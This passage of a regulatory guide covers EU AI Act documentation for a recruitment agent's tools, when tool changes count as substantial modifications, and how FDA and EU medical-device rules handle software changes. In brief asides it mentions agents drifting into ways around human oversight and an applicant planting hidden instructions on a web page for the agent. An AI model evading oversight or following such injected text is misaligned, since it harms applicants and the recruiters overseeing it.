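| Tests | Report E-07, which the head of testing dated and signed, covers the blocked actions, wrong recipients, manipulative CVs and wording for different groups of applicants. All four tools were connected. | 2(g) |
| Updates | If the release or fingerprint changes, the harness switches the tool off until the vendor has tested it and revised this entry. | 1(c), 6 |

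A common mistake is to name the tool but omit its permissions, as in "Email tool, release 2.3.1, for contacting applicants." An assessor cannot tell from this entry whether the agent can send messages without approval or read the recruiter's inbox, which may contain references or medical information. If an administrator later gave the tool access to the whole mailbox, the entry would still look correct.

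The opposite mistake is to describe a tool's permissions but omit its version, as in "The email tool sends messages to applicants after a recruiter approves them." If release 2.4 added a field for copying in other people, the entry would not show whether the vendor's tests covered that field or only an earlier release without it.

Even a fingerprint may not be enough for a tool that another company runs. For example, the fingerprint would still match after the change to the document reader. The entry should also include the supplier's version number, if it publishes one, and the date on which the vendor last tested the tool's output.

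### What to repeat in the instructions for deployers

The employer does not normally receive the technical file, so it relies on the instructions for use. Article 13 requires these instructions to be concise, complete, correct and clear. They must cover the intended purpose, the expected accuracy and the circumstances that could alter it, known risks including those from foreseeable misuse, human oversight, maintenance and software updates, any pre-determined changes and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs.

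For an agent, the instructions should therefore name the tools or classes of tools that the accuracy figures cover. They should also explain who may add a connector, which actions need approval and when to contact the vendor. The recruitment vendor might write: "Our accuracy figures apply to the agent with the four tools listed here. Other sources of information about applicants may change the ranking. Contact us before connecting one." The employer doesn't need the test logs or security design details.

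The instructions are also part of the technical file. The vendor should check them against the rest of the file and the sales material, since all three define the intended purpose. If the file requires a recruiter to approve every email while the brochure offers "fully automated candidate communication", an authority could reasonably doubt the file.

Article 13 allows instructions in digital form, so a provider can publish the current list of tools on a web page. For most listed uses, including recruitment, the provider must also submit electronic instructions to the EU database and keep them up to date. A provider that changes the web page may therefore have to update the registration.

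### Keeping the file, and a simpler form for smaller companies

Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical file, the quality management documents and the declaration of conformity available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. If the provider goes bankrupt or closes before then, national rules determine how the documents stay available.

Article 18 does not specify whether each update starts a new ten-year period. A cautious vendor would keep every dated version of the file for ten years after it last supplied the corresponding version of the agent. If the vendor overwrote the old email entry whenever the tool changed, an authority could not find out from the file what the agent could do when it rejected a particular applicant. The logs may already have been deleted, because the Act's minimum period for keeping them is six months.

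Smaller companies can provide the Annex IV information in a simplified way. The original Act gave this option to small and medium-sized enterprises, and the European Union's 2026 amendment extended it to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown that category but face similar administrative burdens. A company that takes the option must use a form that the Commission is to draw up, and notified bodies must accept it. Article 11 sets no deadline for the form, and until it is available, a small vendor should plan on writing the full file. The form will simplify only how companies present the information, so a small vendor will still have to cover every Annex IV element, including its agent's tools.

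### The state of the standards

Point 7 of Annex IV requires a list of the harmonised standards the provider applied. The quality management standard, EN 18286:2026, is the furthest advanced. Many guides still use its draft name, prEN 18286. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published the relevant decision in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard has given a presumption of conformity only since that publication.

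EN 18286 has a limited effect on the technical file, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything". The standard supports Article 17, which requires written procedures for matters such as testing, record-keeping, supply security and managing modifications. It can help a vendor decide who reviews a new connector and who updates the file. Following the standard does not show that the email tool is secure or that a recruiter can oversee it properly.

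Those subjects belong to other standards, on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, data quality and bias. Nannini and colleagues reported that these were still confidential working drafts in early 2026, due for completion in the last quarter of the year. They also cite a warning by The Future Society, a policy organisation, that the standards will probably not fully address the risks from agents. Before listing any of these standards, a provider should check which ones the Commission has cited in the Official Journal. Where the provider has applied no harmonised standard, point 7 requires a detailed description of its own solutions. For the email tool, these would include the send-only permission, the recipient check and the recruiter's approval.

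## Deciding whether a tool change is a substantial modification

If a tool change made after the conformity assessment is a substantial modification, the agent counts as a new system and needs a new assessment, and a customer that made the change becomes the new system's provider. If the modification is not substantial, the declaration of conformity remains valid, and the vendor only has to keep the technical documentation up to date and continue monitoring.

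### The wording of the definition

Under Article 3(23), in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a change to an AI system is a substantial modification if it meets all of these conditions:

- It happens after the system has gone on the market or into service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose that the assessment covered.

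It is usually clear that a tool change comes after the system has been supplied. An employer that connects its staff database on installation day, even before the agent has screened anyone, is changing a system that the vendor has already supplied.

Any vendor can foresee that customers will connect other databases, but the definition refers to what the vendor foresaw or planned "in the initial conformity assessment", which makes the foresight condition harder to rely on. A European Parliament negotiating text, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, referred instead to the initial risk assessment. Under that version, a line in the risk register about customers' databases might have been enough. The final wording suggests that the vendor must also have checked whether the agent would still comply. Parliament's text also covered "a series of modifications", while the final text refers only to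 "a change", which makes it harder to deal with many small changes that add up.

The word "affected" is the hardest to interpret. On a broad reading, it covers every unforeseen tool, because the technical file is itself a high-risk requirement and a new tool makes it incomplete. On a narrow reading, it covers only changes that make the system non-compliant, but then the rule would achieve little, since providers must correct non-compliant systems anyway. It makes more sense to treat a change as affecting compliance if the original evidence no longer shows that the system meets the requirements.

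Recital 128, as published on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, supports that reading. It calls for a new assessment after a change that "may affect" a system's compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A new operating system may not make a recruitment agent less accurate, but the vendor tested the agent on the old one.

A recital can help courts interpret an article but can't override it, so a vendor could still argue that a tool change is a substantial modification only if it actually affects compliance, and that the vendor may test the changed agent before deciding. This argument often makes little practical difference to the vendor of a recruitment agent, because the vendor carries out the assessment itself and would run much the same tests either way. It matters more to a customer, because the answer determines whether the customer becomes the provider.

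A change of purpose counts as a substantial modification even if the agent performs perfectly. CERRE considers it safe to assume that a move from one listed high-risk use to another is substantial, for example from recruitment to decisions about promotion. An expansion within one listed use is less clear. For example, a retailer might buy a system to screen applicants for shop jobs, then start using it for every job it advertises. The system would still be screening applicants, but it would affect more people and might process CVs unlike those in the vendor's tests.

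A customer can also use a system outside its intended purpose without modifying it. The Act calls this "reasonably foreseeable misuse" if it may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, but it does not specify where misuse ends and a new purpose begins. A recruiter who once asks the agent to compare two existing employees has probably misused it. An HR department that connects the agent to staff records and runs the same comparison every quarter has more plausibly given it a new purpose.

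### The Blue Guide and the Machinery Regulation

Recital 128 describes substantial modification as an established concept in EU product law. The Commission's Blue Guide explains how the concept applies to software. The guide is non-binding, but market surveillance authorities rely on it heavily. The Machinery Regulation has its own definition, which will apply from January 2027. The table compares both with the AI Act, using summaries by Nannini and colleagues and by Ferrario (2026) in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*.

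| Test | What the change is compared with | Effect that makes it substantial | Further condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue Guide, for software | The initial risk assessment | The functions, type or performance change, and the hazard changes or the risk increases | Someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service |
| Machinery Regulation | What the manufacturer foresaw or planned | A new hazard or a greater existing risk affects safety | None in Ferrario's summary |
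| AI Act | The initial conformity assessment | Compliance is affected, or the intended purpose changes | None |

The AI Act's test covers changes that the other two tests might not cover. Suppose an employer adds a connector whose calls don't appear in the agent's logs. The connector creates no obvious hazard, so adding it might not count as a substantial modification under the machinery definition, but it undermines compliance with the AI Act's logging requirement.

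The AI Act also does not expressly require a change to increase risk before it counts as a substantial modification. If the employer has a second recruiter approve every rejection, human oversight improves, yet compliance is arguably "affected". Requiring a new assessment for this would be perverse. Because the recital refers to the established concept, there is a good case for excluding changes that only reduce risk.

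Nannini and colleagues argue that the Blue Guide's test suits firmware updates and separate patches but not agents that adapt continuously. They doubt whether a company makes a product "available" again when a running agent changes its behaviour without a new release. The AI Act has no such condition, so this doubt doesn't apply to it. They also object that gradual drift offers no single change to compare with the assessed baseline, which is a problem under the Act too. Connecting a database is easier to judge because it happens at a particular moment, even if nobody tells the vendor.

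A new assessment can reuse some earlier tests. CERRE notes that the Blue Guide does not require a manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects of a product that the modification does not affect. After the employer connects a new database, the new assessment could probably reuse the tests of the email tool's send-only permission, but not the tests of the ranking.

### Whether an agent changes itself by choosing a tool

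An agent doesn't become a different system each time it calls its calendar tool. It is less obvious whether calling a service that nobody had connected before changes the system.

Nannini and colleagues sort the ways an agent's behaviour can change into three categories:

- Anticipated behaviour includes choosing tools from a documented catalogue, learning from text within a session and retrieving documents. It alters neither the model's weights nor the system's architecture, and it is not a substantial modification if the initial assessment properly covered it.
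- Continued learning includes updating the model's weights on data from use, for example by fine-tuning it on conversations with users. This may be a substantial modification, unless the provider assessed it in advance as a pre-determined change.
- Emergent drift includes finding unexpected uses for tools, building up memory across sessions, combining tools to do work outside the documented uses, and developing ways around human oversight.

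For legal purposes, it is simplest to treat a service that the agent finds in an outside registry as a new tool. The service doesn't fit neatly into any of the categories above, because it wasn't in a documented catalogue, the model's weights stay the same, and the agent makes the connection at a particular moment.

A vendor could reply that this is not a change to the system. The vendor built the agent to search the registry, the code has not changed since the sale, and the Act's definition of an AI system provides for autonomy and even "adaptiveness after deployment". Calling a new service would then be part of the agent's normal operation, like opening a CV it has not seen before.

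However, Article 3(23) doesn't require a change to the code or specify who must make the modification. CERRE also lists adding external tools among the changes that can alter a system's risks. Under Article 25, as it appears on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a customer or other third party takes on the provider's duties only if "they make" a substantial modification. An agent's own choice could therefore make the system count as new without making the customer its provider.

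The arguments for treating a call to an unknown service as a change seem stronger where the service gives the agent an ability it lacked, such as analysing video. But a vendor gains little by showing that such a call is not a change, because the ability to call unknown services would then have belonged to the original agent. The initial assessment should therefore have covered that ability, including everything in the registry.

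### Whether agents with untraceable drift can be sold

Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers cannot currently place high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market. They reason that a provider needs to know whether the agent still behaves as it did in the assessment. If the provider can't tell a real shift from ordinary variation in the model's output, it can't determine whether a substantial modification has occurred. It also can't show that the agent meets the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, or monitor it properly after sale.

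Much of this is convincing. The Act requires providers to evaluate whether a system still complies after sale, and they can't do that without knowing which tools and memory the agent had when it produced a result. An agent that doesn't let them find this out would be defective from the start, so an authority wouldn't need to prove that it was modified later.

Under the amended Act, the high-risk duties don't start for recruitment agents until December 2027, and the grace period may protect agents already on sale for longer. The paper is therefore wrong to describe the requirements as already binding and its conclusion as the current legal position.

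The word "untraceable" also needs care, because a provider may be able to detect a shift it can't explain. If a vendor reruns its ranking tests every week and accuracy falls, the vendor knows the agent has moved away from the baseline even if it can't find the cause. The argument by Nannini and colleagues concerns agents whose provider can't detect the shift at all. Requiring an explanation for every change in behaviour would go too far, since Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance, not identical outputs.

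How many agents this rules out depends on how good the tests are. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Rath of multi-agent systems, which found that drift is measurable but follows irregular paths that current monitoring tools are not designed to detect. They also report that no published tools yet let providers show compliance when such systems drift.

A vendor can reduce the problem by giving the recruitment agent a closed tool list, fixing its model version and clearing its memory after each vacancy, which together remove most of the ways it can drift. An agent with a permanent memory and access to an open registry will be much harder to defend.

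### Where added tools fit, and the case for exempting routine updates

CERRE proposes that the Commission's guidance should distinguish four layers at which a change can alter a system's risks:

- The model layer covers changes such as fine-tuning on different data or revising the architecture.
- The system layer covers external tools, additional data sources, agent scaffolding (roughly, the harness) and system prompts that unlock new capabilities.
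- The safeguards layer covers input and output filters, guardrails and safety thresholds.
- The organisational layer covers human oversight and responsibility for monitoring after sale.

A new tool belongs to the system layer, but it may affect the other layers. If an administrator replaces the email tool's send-only permission with access to the whole mailbox, the change gives the agent a new source of data and removes a safeguard. If the agent then drafts more emails than the recruiters can check, human oversight also weakens.

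After using the layers to find a change's effects, a provider still has to decide whether the change is substantial. CERRE suggests asking whether it adds functions with new or greater risks, or significantly alters the system's performance or qualities such as bias, robustness and interpretability. Its examples of changes that may affect compliance include adding functions that let a system use external tools and act more autonomously. The Commission could make the test more predictable by publishing lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial.

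CERRE also argues that routine updates should normally stay outside the rule. Developers update AI systems constantly, and some would put off improvements if each one risked a new assessment. Such delays are a serious concern for security in particular, because a vendor that finds a flaw in its calendar tool should be able to fix it the same day.

But an update that is routine for the company can still have large effects. In one of CERRE's variations on its recruitment example, the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version, which significantly affects accuracy. In another, the HR department uses the vendor's settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. This may change the system's risks even though nobody has touched the code or the training data. Switching on a connector in the same settings page could have a similar effect.

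The Blue Guide treats software updates as maintenance only if they leave compliance unaffected. A provider therefore has to establish whether an update affects compliance before calling it maintenance, so the guide doesn't settle whether a given tool change is a substantial modification.

The companies that gave support or input to CERRE's series, including Apple and Microsoft, could benefit from a narrow rule, but the paper also suggests checking periodically whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification. The paper's argument is a good reason for a quick procedure for minor updates, but that procedure should still check what each update changes.

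### Ferrario's identity criterion

An AI system needs a new assessment when it is legally no longer the same system. Ferrario therefore draws on work in the philosophy of artefacts about when a changed object remains the same object. On this account, an AI system remains the same system if it keeps its function, its "trustworthiness profile" and its "trustworthiness level".

The function is what the system's designers made it to do, such as ranking applicants. The profile is the set of qualities the system needs to work properly in its setting, such as accuracy and fairness, with a method of measuring each. The level is a grade that combines the measurements.

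In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) write the level as T(t) = L(m(t)), where m(t) is the list of measurements at time t and L is a rule that sorts any such list into one of several bands. The system remains the same between times t₁ and t₂ if its function and profile are unchanged and T(t₁) = T(t₂).

Their toy example measures only accuracy, which it divides into three bands with boundaries at 0.68 and 0.9. Under these bands, the recruitment agent would remain the same system if its accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.91, but not if it fell from 0.91 to 0.89. They prefer bands to a smooth scale because small fluctuations then matter less. However, a score that hovers around 0.9 would still keep switching bands, so a provider would need a further rule, such as waiting for several low results in a row.

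Under this criterion, the recruitment agent would probably still be the same agent after the calendar update. Connecting the performance-review database would make it a different agent if the employer used it to evaluate existing staff, because the agent would have a new function. The video service would probably change the profile, since the vendor would need new measurements, for example of how the service treats applicants with speech impairments. For web search and the rewritten document reader, the answer would depend on whether the measured level changed.

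The criterion is most useful for the document reader, whose change does not appear in the tool list, because the vendor applies it by measuring how well the agent works. Ferrario offers it as a conceptual and auditing aid, not a validated compliance procedure, and parts of it fit the Act poorly.

The main difficulty is that Ferrario's combined grade would allow a temporary fall in one quality if the others remained high, whereas the Act applies each requirement separately. Under the Act, an improvement in a recruitment agent's overall accuracy could not offset a new bias against older applicants.

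The criterion can also penalise improvements because, read strictly, it makes an agent a new system when its accuracy rises into a higher band. In Ferrario's example of a hospital triage system, adding fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation also changes the profile. The improved system would then be a new one, unless the provider had planned those additions in advance.

### A sequence of questions

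For a high-risk agent that is already on sale, the legal test can become four questions:

1. What differs from the assessed baseline? Compare the tools, their versions and permissions, the data they handle and the results they return. If nothing differs, stop here.
2. Did the initial assessment cover the difference? The file should name the tool, or a class that includes it, and contain relevant tests. If it does, the change is not a substantial modification.
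3. Does the agent now have a different intended purpose? If so, the change is a substantial modification.
4. Does the original evidence still show that the agent meets each high-risk requirement? Go through risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If the evidence fails for any of them, treat the change as a substantial modification.

The fourth question uses the reading of "affected" that best fits Recital 128, which is more cautious than the wording of Article 3(23) requires. Whoever answers the question should keep a dated note of their reasons, even if they conclude that nothing more is necessary. The legal uncertainty makes this note more valuable, because an authority may later view the same facts differently.

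The following table applies the questions to the recruitment agent. It assumes that the initial assessment covered only the four original tools, in the versions the vendor tested.

| Change | Did the assessment cover it? | Is there a new purpose? | Is the original evidence still good? | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar update | No | No | Probably | Not substantial |
| Performance-review database | No | Yes, if HR evaluates existing staff | No | Substantial |
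| Web search | No | No | Not if the results can influence the ranking | Probably substantial |
| Video-interview analysis | No | Probably not | No | Substantial, or the initial assessment was inadequate |
| Rewritten document reader | No | No | Unknown without new tests | Depends on the tests |

### The arguments on each change

The calendar update is the easiest case. It gives the agent a better way of finding a free hour, which should not alter who gets an interview because scheduling happens after the agent has ranked the applicants. The best argument for calling the update substantial is that the vendor tested the old tool description, and a new one can change when the agent uses the tool.

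New data or a new action would change the answer. If the updated schema included a field for notes, the agent could copy its opinion of an applicant into a calendar that the whole interview panel can read. The vendor can find such changes by comparing the old and new definitions and checking what the tool's code does with each field.

The performance-review database is the clearest example of a substantial modification. It resembles the retailer's change in CERRE's example, where the staff data had not been used in the original training or validation. The reviews may also reflect managers' prejudices, which the vendor's bias tests could not have detected because they didn't include the reviews.

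The employer's best defence is that it uses the database only for employees who apply for advertised jobs. That is still recruitment, so the purpose may not have changed. The new data would still be a problem unless the vendor had tested the agent with internal applicants and reviews of this kind. If it had, the next question is whether HR has also used the agent to evaluate staff who had not applied for a job.

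It is less clear whether adding web search is a substantial modification. The tool only reads, and a recruiter could search for an applicant by hand, so the employer can argue that the agent only saves time. But the agent may find the criminal record of someone with the same name, or a photograph that reveals the applicant's age. An applicant could also publish a page with hidden instructions for the agent. These risks concern accuracy, bias and cybersecurity, and the vendor's original tests covered none of them.

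The answer depends on whether search results can reach the model when it ranks applicants. If the harness allows search only in a separate task, such as finding directions to the office, and keeps the results out of the applicant's record, the original evidence about ranking still applies. If the results enter the same context as the CVs, the change is probably substantial. Instructing the model not to use them would be only weak evidence that they don't affect the ranking.

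For the video service, the vendor's best argument is again that the agent was operating normally and did not change. The vendor could add that the connection may have ended with the task, but Article 3(23) sets no minimum duration, and a ranking based on the service would remain after the connection ended.

The best evidence would be the vendor's description of the registry in the technical file. If the registry was a catalogue of services the vendor had tested, including this one, choosing from it was anticipated behaviour. The assumptions behind the table rule out that case, so either the change was unforeseen or the vendor's initial assessment was inadequate.

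The draft classification guidelines may make it harder to treat the service as outside the agent. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, they cover agentic systems that coordinate linked actions when those actions serve a high-risk purpose. The guidelines concern classification, not modification, but it would be odd to consider the linked actions when deciding whether the system is high-risk and ignore them when deciding whether it has changed.

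The document reader is the most uncertain case. The definition requires a change "to an AI system", and the vendor can argue that there was none, because another company changed its own service while the recruitment agent's code and tool list stayed the same.

The recital's example of a new operating system suggests that changing a component can be a substantial modification even when another company supplies it, since operating systems often come from another company too. The relevant criterion is whether the service works as part of the agent, and the document reader does.

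An example from CERRE shows how changing one AI system can affect another that depends on it. A hospital uses one system to estimate patients' surgical risk and another to watch for deterioration after surgery. The monitoring system sets its alarm thresholds based on the risk estimate. When the provider of the first system recalibrates it, the estimates for elderly patients improve, and the update falls within a plan that the provider declared in advance. But the alarms may now work less well, because nobody validated them with the new estimates. If the two systems are judged separately, perhaps neither has undergone a substantial modification.

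The vendor can largely determine by experiment whether the change to the document reader is substantial. It should run the CVs from its original tests through the new version and compare the summaries, the rankings and the results for different groups of applicants. If all of these stay within the limits in the technical file, the original evidence still holds and the change is not substantial. If the document reader now omits career breaks, for example, and the ranking of parents shifts noticeably, the vendor should treat the change as substantial.

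Recruiters may need to be told about the new reader even if the results stay within the limits. Ferrario and Hatherley use the term "update opacity" for cases where users can't tell why a system now gives a different output for the same input. They recommend telling users about permitted changes large enough to affect how they should rely on the system, but not about every update. A recruiter who has learned that the agent underrates applicants with unusual CV layouts may be correcting for this by hand. If the new reader handles those layouts well, the same correction will make the recruiter overrate those applicants.

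## How medical device rules decide that a software change needs new review

The AI Act's test for substantial modification still lacks official guidelines, but medical device regulators have dealt with a similar question for much longer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first published guidance on it in 1997, and both American and European guidance now include worked examples for software.

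### The US rule

Many medical devices reach the US market through a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) quotes the federal rule on later changes. The manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) before making either of these:

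- a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness
- a major change in its intended use

The word "could" makes this rule cautious. A manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) if its risk assessment finds that a significant effect is possible, even if the changed device passes all its routine tests. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a vendor can argue that the rule does not apply to a change because the test results were good. The US rule also covers improvements, so a manufacturer that changes its software to produce significantly better clinical outcomes will probably need a new submission.

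The manufacturer can't sell the changed device until the FDA clears it. According to the FDA's *Is a new 510(k) required for a modification to the device?*, there is no procedure for amending an existing 510(k). However, a "Special 510(k)", based on summaries of the manufacturer's own design work, may be enough if the intended use and basic technology stay the same. The regulations, published on the government's eCFR website, require data showing the manufacturer has considered how the change might affect safety and effectiveness.

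### The FDA's four questions

The FDA acknowledges that it and manufacturers have sometimes interpreted "significant" and "major" differently. Its software guidance, which is not binding, therefore breaks the decision into four questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the software or the device? If so, the manufacturer probably doesn't need a new 510(k).
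2. Does the change only return the device to the specification of the most recently cleared version? If so, the manufacturer again probably doesn't need one.
3. Does the change create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, or does it require a new or different safeguard against such harm? If so, the manufacturer probably needs a new 510(k).
4. Could the change significantly affect clinical functions or performance directly associated with the intended use? If so, the manufacturer probably needs a new 510(k).

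"Significant harm" means something like death, permanent impairment or an injury that needs professional medical treatment. Manufacturers normally estimate a risk from the severity and probability of the harm. Software faults tend to be systematic, so their probability is hard to calculate. The FDA recommends using severity alone if the manufacturer can't estimate the overall probability of harm.

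Some changes need more thought even if the four questions raise no concern. For example, a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may require a new 510(k) even when the manufacturer claims the same performance as before. The FDA's companion document, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), covers changes to labelling or intended use.

The software guidance is most helpful where it pairs similar examples that have different answers. In one pair, the maker of a surgical robot wants fewer false alarms from the system that stops the instrument after a fault. If the maker widens the limit on how far the instrument's tip may travel before stopping, it needs a new 510(k), even though its own analysis found the wider limit safe. If it only improves the calculation of movement and keeps the limit, the change does not require a new 510(k) under the guidance's third question.

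In another pair of examples, the need for a new submission depends on how a manufacturer makes a laboratory analyser faster, not on how much faster it becomes. Shortening a chemical reaction to gain 20% requires a new submission because the shorter reaction could alter the test results, while moving samples to the instrument more quickly to gain 5% doesn't.

### The record of a decision not to submit

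If the manufacturer concludes that a change doesn't need a new 510(k), it writes down its analysis and keeps the record, which the FDA calls documenting the change "to file". The FDA doesn't prescribe a form. Its examples consist of a description of the change, the relevant question, a yes or no answer, a short rationale and the outcome, and most would fit on half a page.

For each software change, the manufacturer should compare the changed device with the version in its most recent clearance, not with the previous release. Otherwise, many small updates could add up to a large change without any one of them seeming significant. The manufacturer must also reconsider its decision about whether the change needs new review if routine testing produces unexpected results.

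FDA investigators can ask to see these records. When the company next submits a 510(k) for the device, it should describe the earlier changes it didn't submit, if they concern details that a first 510(k) would have included. But until an inspection or a new submission, the FDA may not know that the company made a decision, so the arrangement depends heavily on manufacturers answering the questions honestly.

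The quality-system rules that require these records have changed since 2017 and are now based on ISO 13485, an international standard for device manufacturers. A note in the FDA's companion guidance describes the standard's requirements as substantially similar overall to the old ones.

### What European manufacturers put to their notified body

In Europe, manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices usually deal with a notified body instead of a government agency. Annex IX of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) contains the main rules on changes. For the highest-risk devices, the notified body certifies the individual design, and the manufacturer needs its approval for changes that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. The notified body decides whether such a change needs a new assessment or a supplement to the certificate.

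For many other devices, the certificate covers the manufacturer's quality management system. The manufacturer must inform the notified body of any plan to change that system substantially or to change the range of devices it covers. Whether a software update counts as such a change can depend on the notified body's procedures and its contract with the manufacturer. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) notes that these procedures and contracts contain definitions and rules for rating changes, so notified bodies would have to revise them before any relaxation of the law had much effect.

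The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro* (2025), published in December, would make the categories clearer. According to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025), notified bodies would have to distinguish changes that a manufacturer can make without notifying them from those it can make without waiting for approval and those it can make only after approval. A manufacturer and its notified body could also agree on some changes in advance.

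### The European flowchart for software

The most detailed European examples come from the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023), usually cited as MDCG 2020-3 Rev.1. It covers only "legacy devices", which manufacturers may still sell under the EU's older directives until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device, as long as they make no significant change to the design or intended purpose. After a significant change, the manufacturer must have the device certified under the MDR before selling it.

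The guidance, which is not binding, expressly does not cover how manufacturers submit changes to notified bodies or how those bodies assess them. It therefore doesn't establish that the same change to a device already certified under the MDR would need a new certificate. Its closest counterpart in the AI Act is the grace period in Article 111, which also ends when a product's design changes significantly.

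The main flowchart exempts corrective actions that a national authority has accepted. It then directs the manufacturer to separate charts for changes to the intended purpose, design, software, materials and sterilisation. A "significant" result on any chart decides the matter. On the software chart, a change is significant if it does any of the following:

- introduces a new operating system or component, or a major change to one
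- modifies the architecture or database structure, or changes an algorithm
- replaces required user input with a closed-loop algorithm, which acts on its own results without waiting for a person
- adds a new user interface, medical feature, channel of interoperability or presentation of data
- worsens the balance of benefit and risk

Most of these questions concern the kind of change, while the FDA's mainly concern its possible effects. The chart's origin may be one reason. SQS's *MDCG 2020-3*, a summary by a Swiss certification body, traces the software chart to the part of Annex VI of the MDR that lists the changes after which software needs a new product identifier. A list of technical features is well suited to deciding when one is needed.

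The chart is stricter than the Medical Device Coordination Group's accompanying examples. Under the chart, any change of algorithm is significant, but the examples exempt an algorithm change that affects how the device is controlled but not diagnosis or treatment. The examples also exempt routine upgrades of a standard operating system, unless the manufacturer has to modify its own software to fit the new version. A manufacturer that uses the chart without the examples will probably classify too many changes as significant.

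### An image reader gains access to patient records

Suppose a company sells software that finds possible tumours on lung scans and rates how suspicious each one looks. The FDA cleared it to work from the scans alone. A new release connects it to the hospital's electronic patient records and adjusts the ratings for each patient's smoking history and earlier diagnoses.

The change isn't a security fix or a return to the old specification, so the first two FDA questions don't exempt it. It probably needs new review under the third. The software might retrieve the wrong patient's record and rate a cancer as harmless, and the delay in treatment could cause significant harm. The cleared version never used records, so it probably has no safeguard against this.

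The FDA has no example involving patient records, but it reaches the same result for a brain monitor that adds a measurement. An error in calculating the new measurement could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis, and the cleared monitor had no control for that error. Even if the change to the image reader did not need new review under the third question, it probably would under the fourth, because the records directly affect the ratings.

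The European chart leads to the same answer more quickly. The change is significant because the connection adds a new channel of interoperability. The Medical Device Coordination Group gives the example of software that gains wireless communication with compatible glucose monitors. If the image reader is a legacy device, the company can't sell the new release under the old certificate. If the reader already has an MDR certificate, the chart doesn't apply directly, but the notified body would very likely want to review the connection before release.

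The US and European rules may lead to different results if the software only displays the record beside the scan and doesn't use it for the ratings. The wrong record could still mislead a radiologist. But if the cleared version already checks patients' identities, and this check also works for the new connection, the manufacturer may be able to justify documenting the change to file in the United States. The change would still add a new channel of interoperability under the wording of the European chart.

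A change of file format is usually much less serious. If the image reader saves the same report as a PDF instead of a text file, the manufacturer has to check that the conversion doesn't lose or garble any findings. It can then record the change in its own files without seeking a new review. The European examples list "reporting format" among the changes that are not significant.

European guidance treats a new format for presenting medical data as a significant change. If a report replaces a percentage with a colour, radiologists may interpret the same result differently. A new format for incoming scans could also matter, because heavy compression might remove details that the software needs to find a tumour.

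| Change to the image reader | Under the FDA's questions | On the European software chart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient records affect the ratings | New 510(k) likely | Significant |
| Patient records appear beside the scan only | Depends on whether existing safeguards prevent mix-ups | Significant |
| The same report has a new file type | Document to file | Not significant |
| The report shows the ratings as colours | Depends on whether radiologists could misread them | Significant |

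### How the AI Act and device law apply together

The image reader will also have to comply with the AI Act. This was in doubt during the negotiations over the 2026 amendment. In March, according to Medical Device Network, the European Parliament voted to move medical devices to Section B of the Act's Annex I, where most of the Act's duties don't apply directly. The final amendment moved only machinery. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry association MedTech Europe said it was disappointed, since it had argued for putting the AI requirements into device law.

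The image reader will therefore be high-risk from August 2028 if device law requires a notified body to assess it. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* calls the result a dual framework, but the manufacturer goes through only one assessment procedure. Under the amended Article 43 of the European Union's AI Act, it follows the procedure in device law, which is extended to cover the AI Act's requirements. Notified bodies for medical devices can assess compliance with those requirements if authorities have already checked certain aspects of their competence and independence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

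The manufacturer still has to apply two tests to each change. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6*, a consultancy's summary of official guidance on how the laws interact, explains that a substantial modification under the AI Act is not automatically a significant change under device law. If the manufacturer specified a change in advance and the initial assessment covered it, the change is not a substantial modification under the AI Act and should not count as a change to the certified device either, according to RAPS's *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI*.

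In the file-format example, suppose the new report is medically identical to the old one, but the software no longer records which version of the algorithm produced each rating. A device specialist might reasonably consider this minor, but it could still affect compliance with the AI Act's logging requirement, and the manufacturer would need to consider whether the change is a substantial modification.

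The Commission's power to limit AI Act duties that device law already covers could remove some of this duplication, but probably not the second test. The power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, but Article 3 defines a substantial modification and Article 43 requires the repeat assessment. The Commission could therefore reduce the requirements against which a manufacturer judges a change, but it could not abolish the test itself. The December 2025 proposal on device law would also amend the list in Annex I, so the division between the two laws could change again.

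### What carries over to agents

The easiest practice for agent vendors to copy is writing down the decision for every change. For the recruitment agent's calendar update, the vendor could record that the tool's inputs and permissions are the same, that scheduling happens after ranking, and that the tests produced no unexpected results. This would take a few minutes, and an authority that later disagreed could at least see which assumption was wrong.

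Agent vendors would also benefit from pairs of similar examples, like the pair for the surgical robot. The Commission could include such pairs in the lists that CERRE proposes. One pair could contrast web search whose results can reach the ranking with web search whose results can't.

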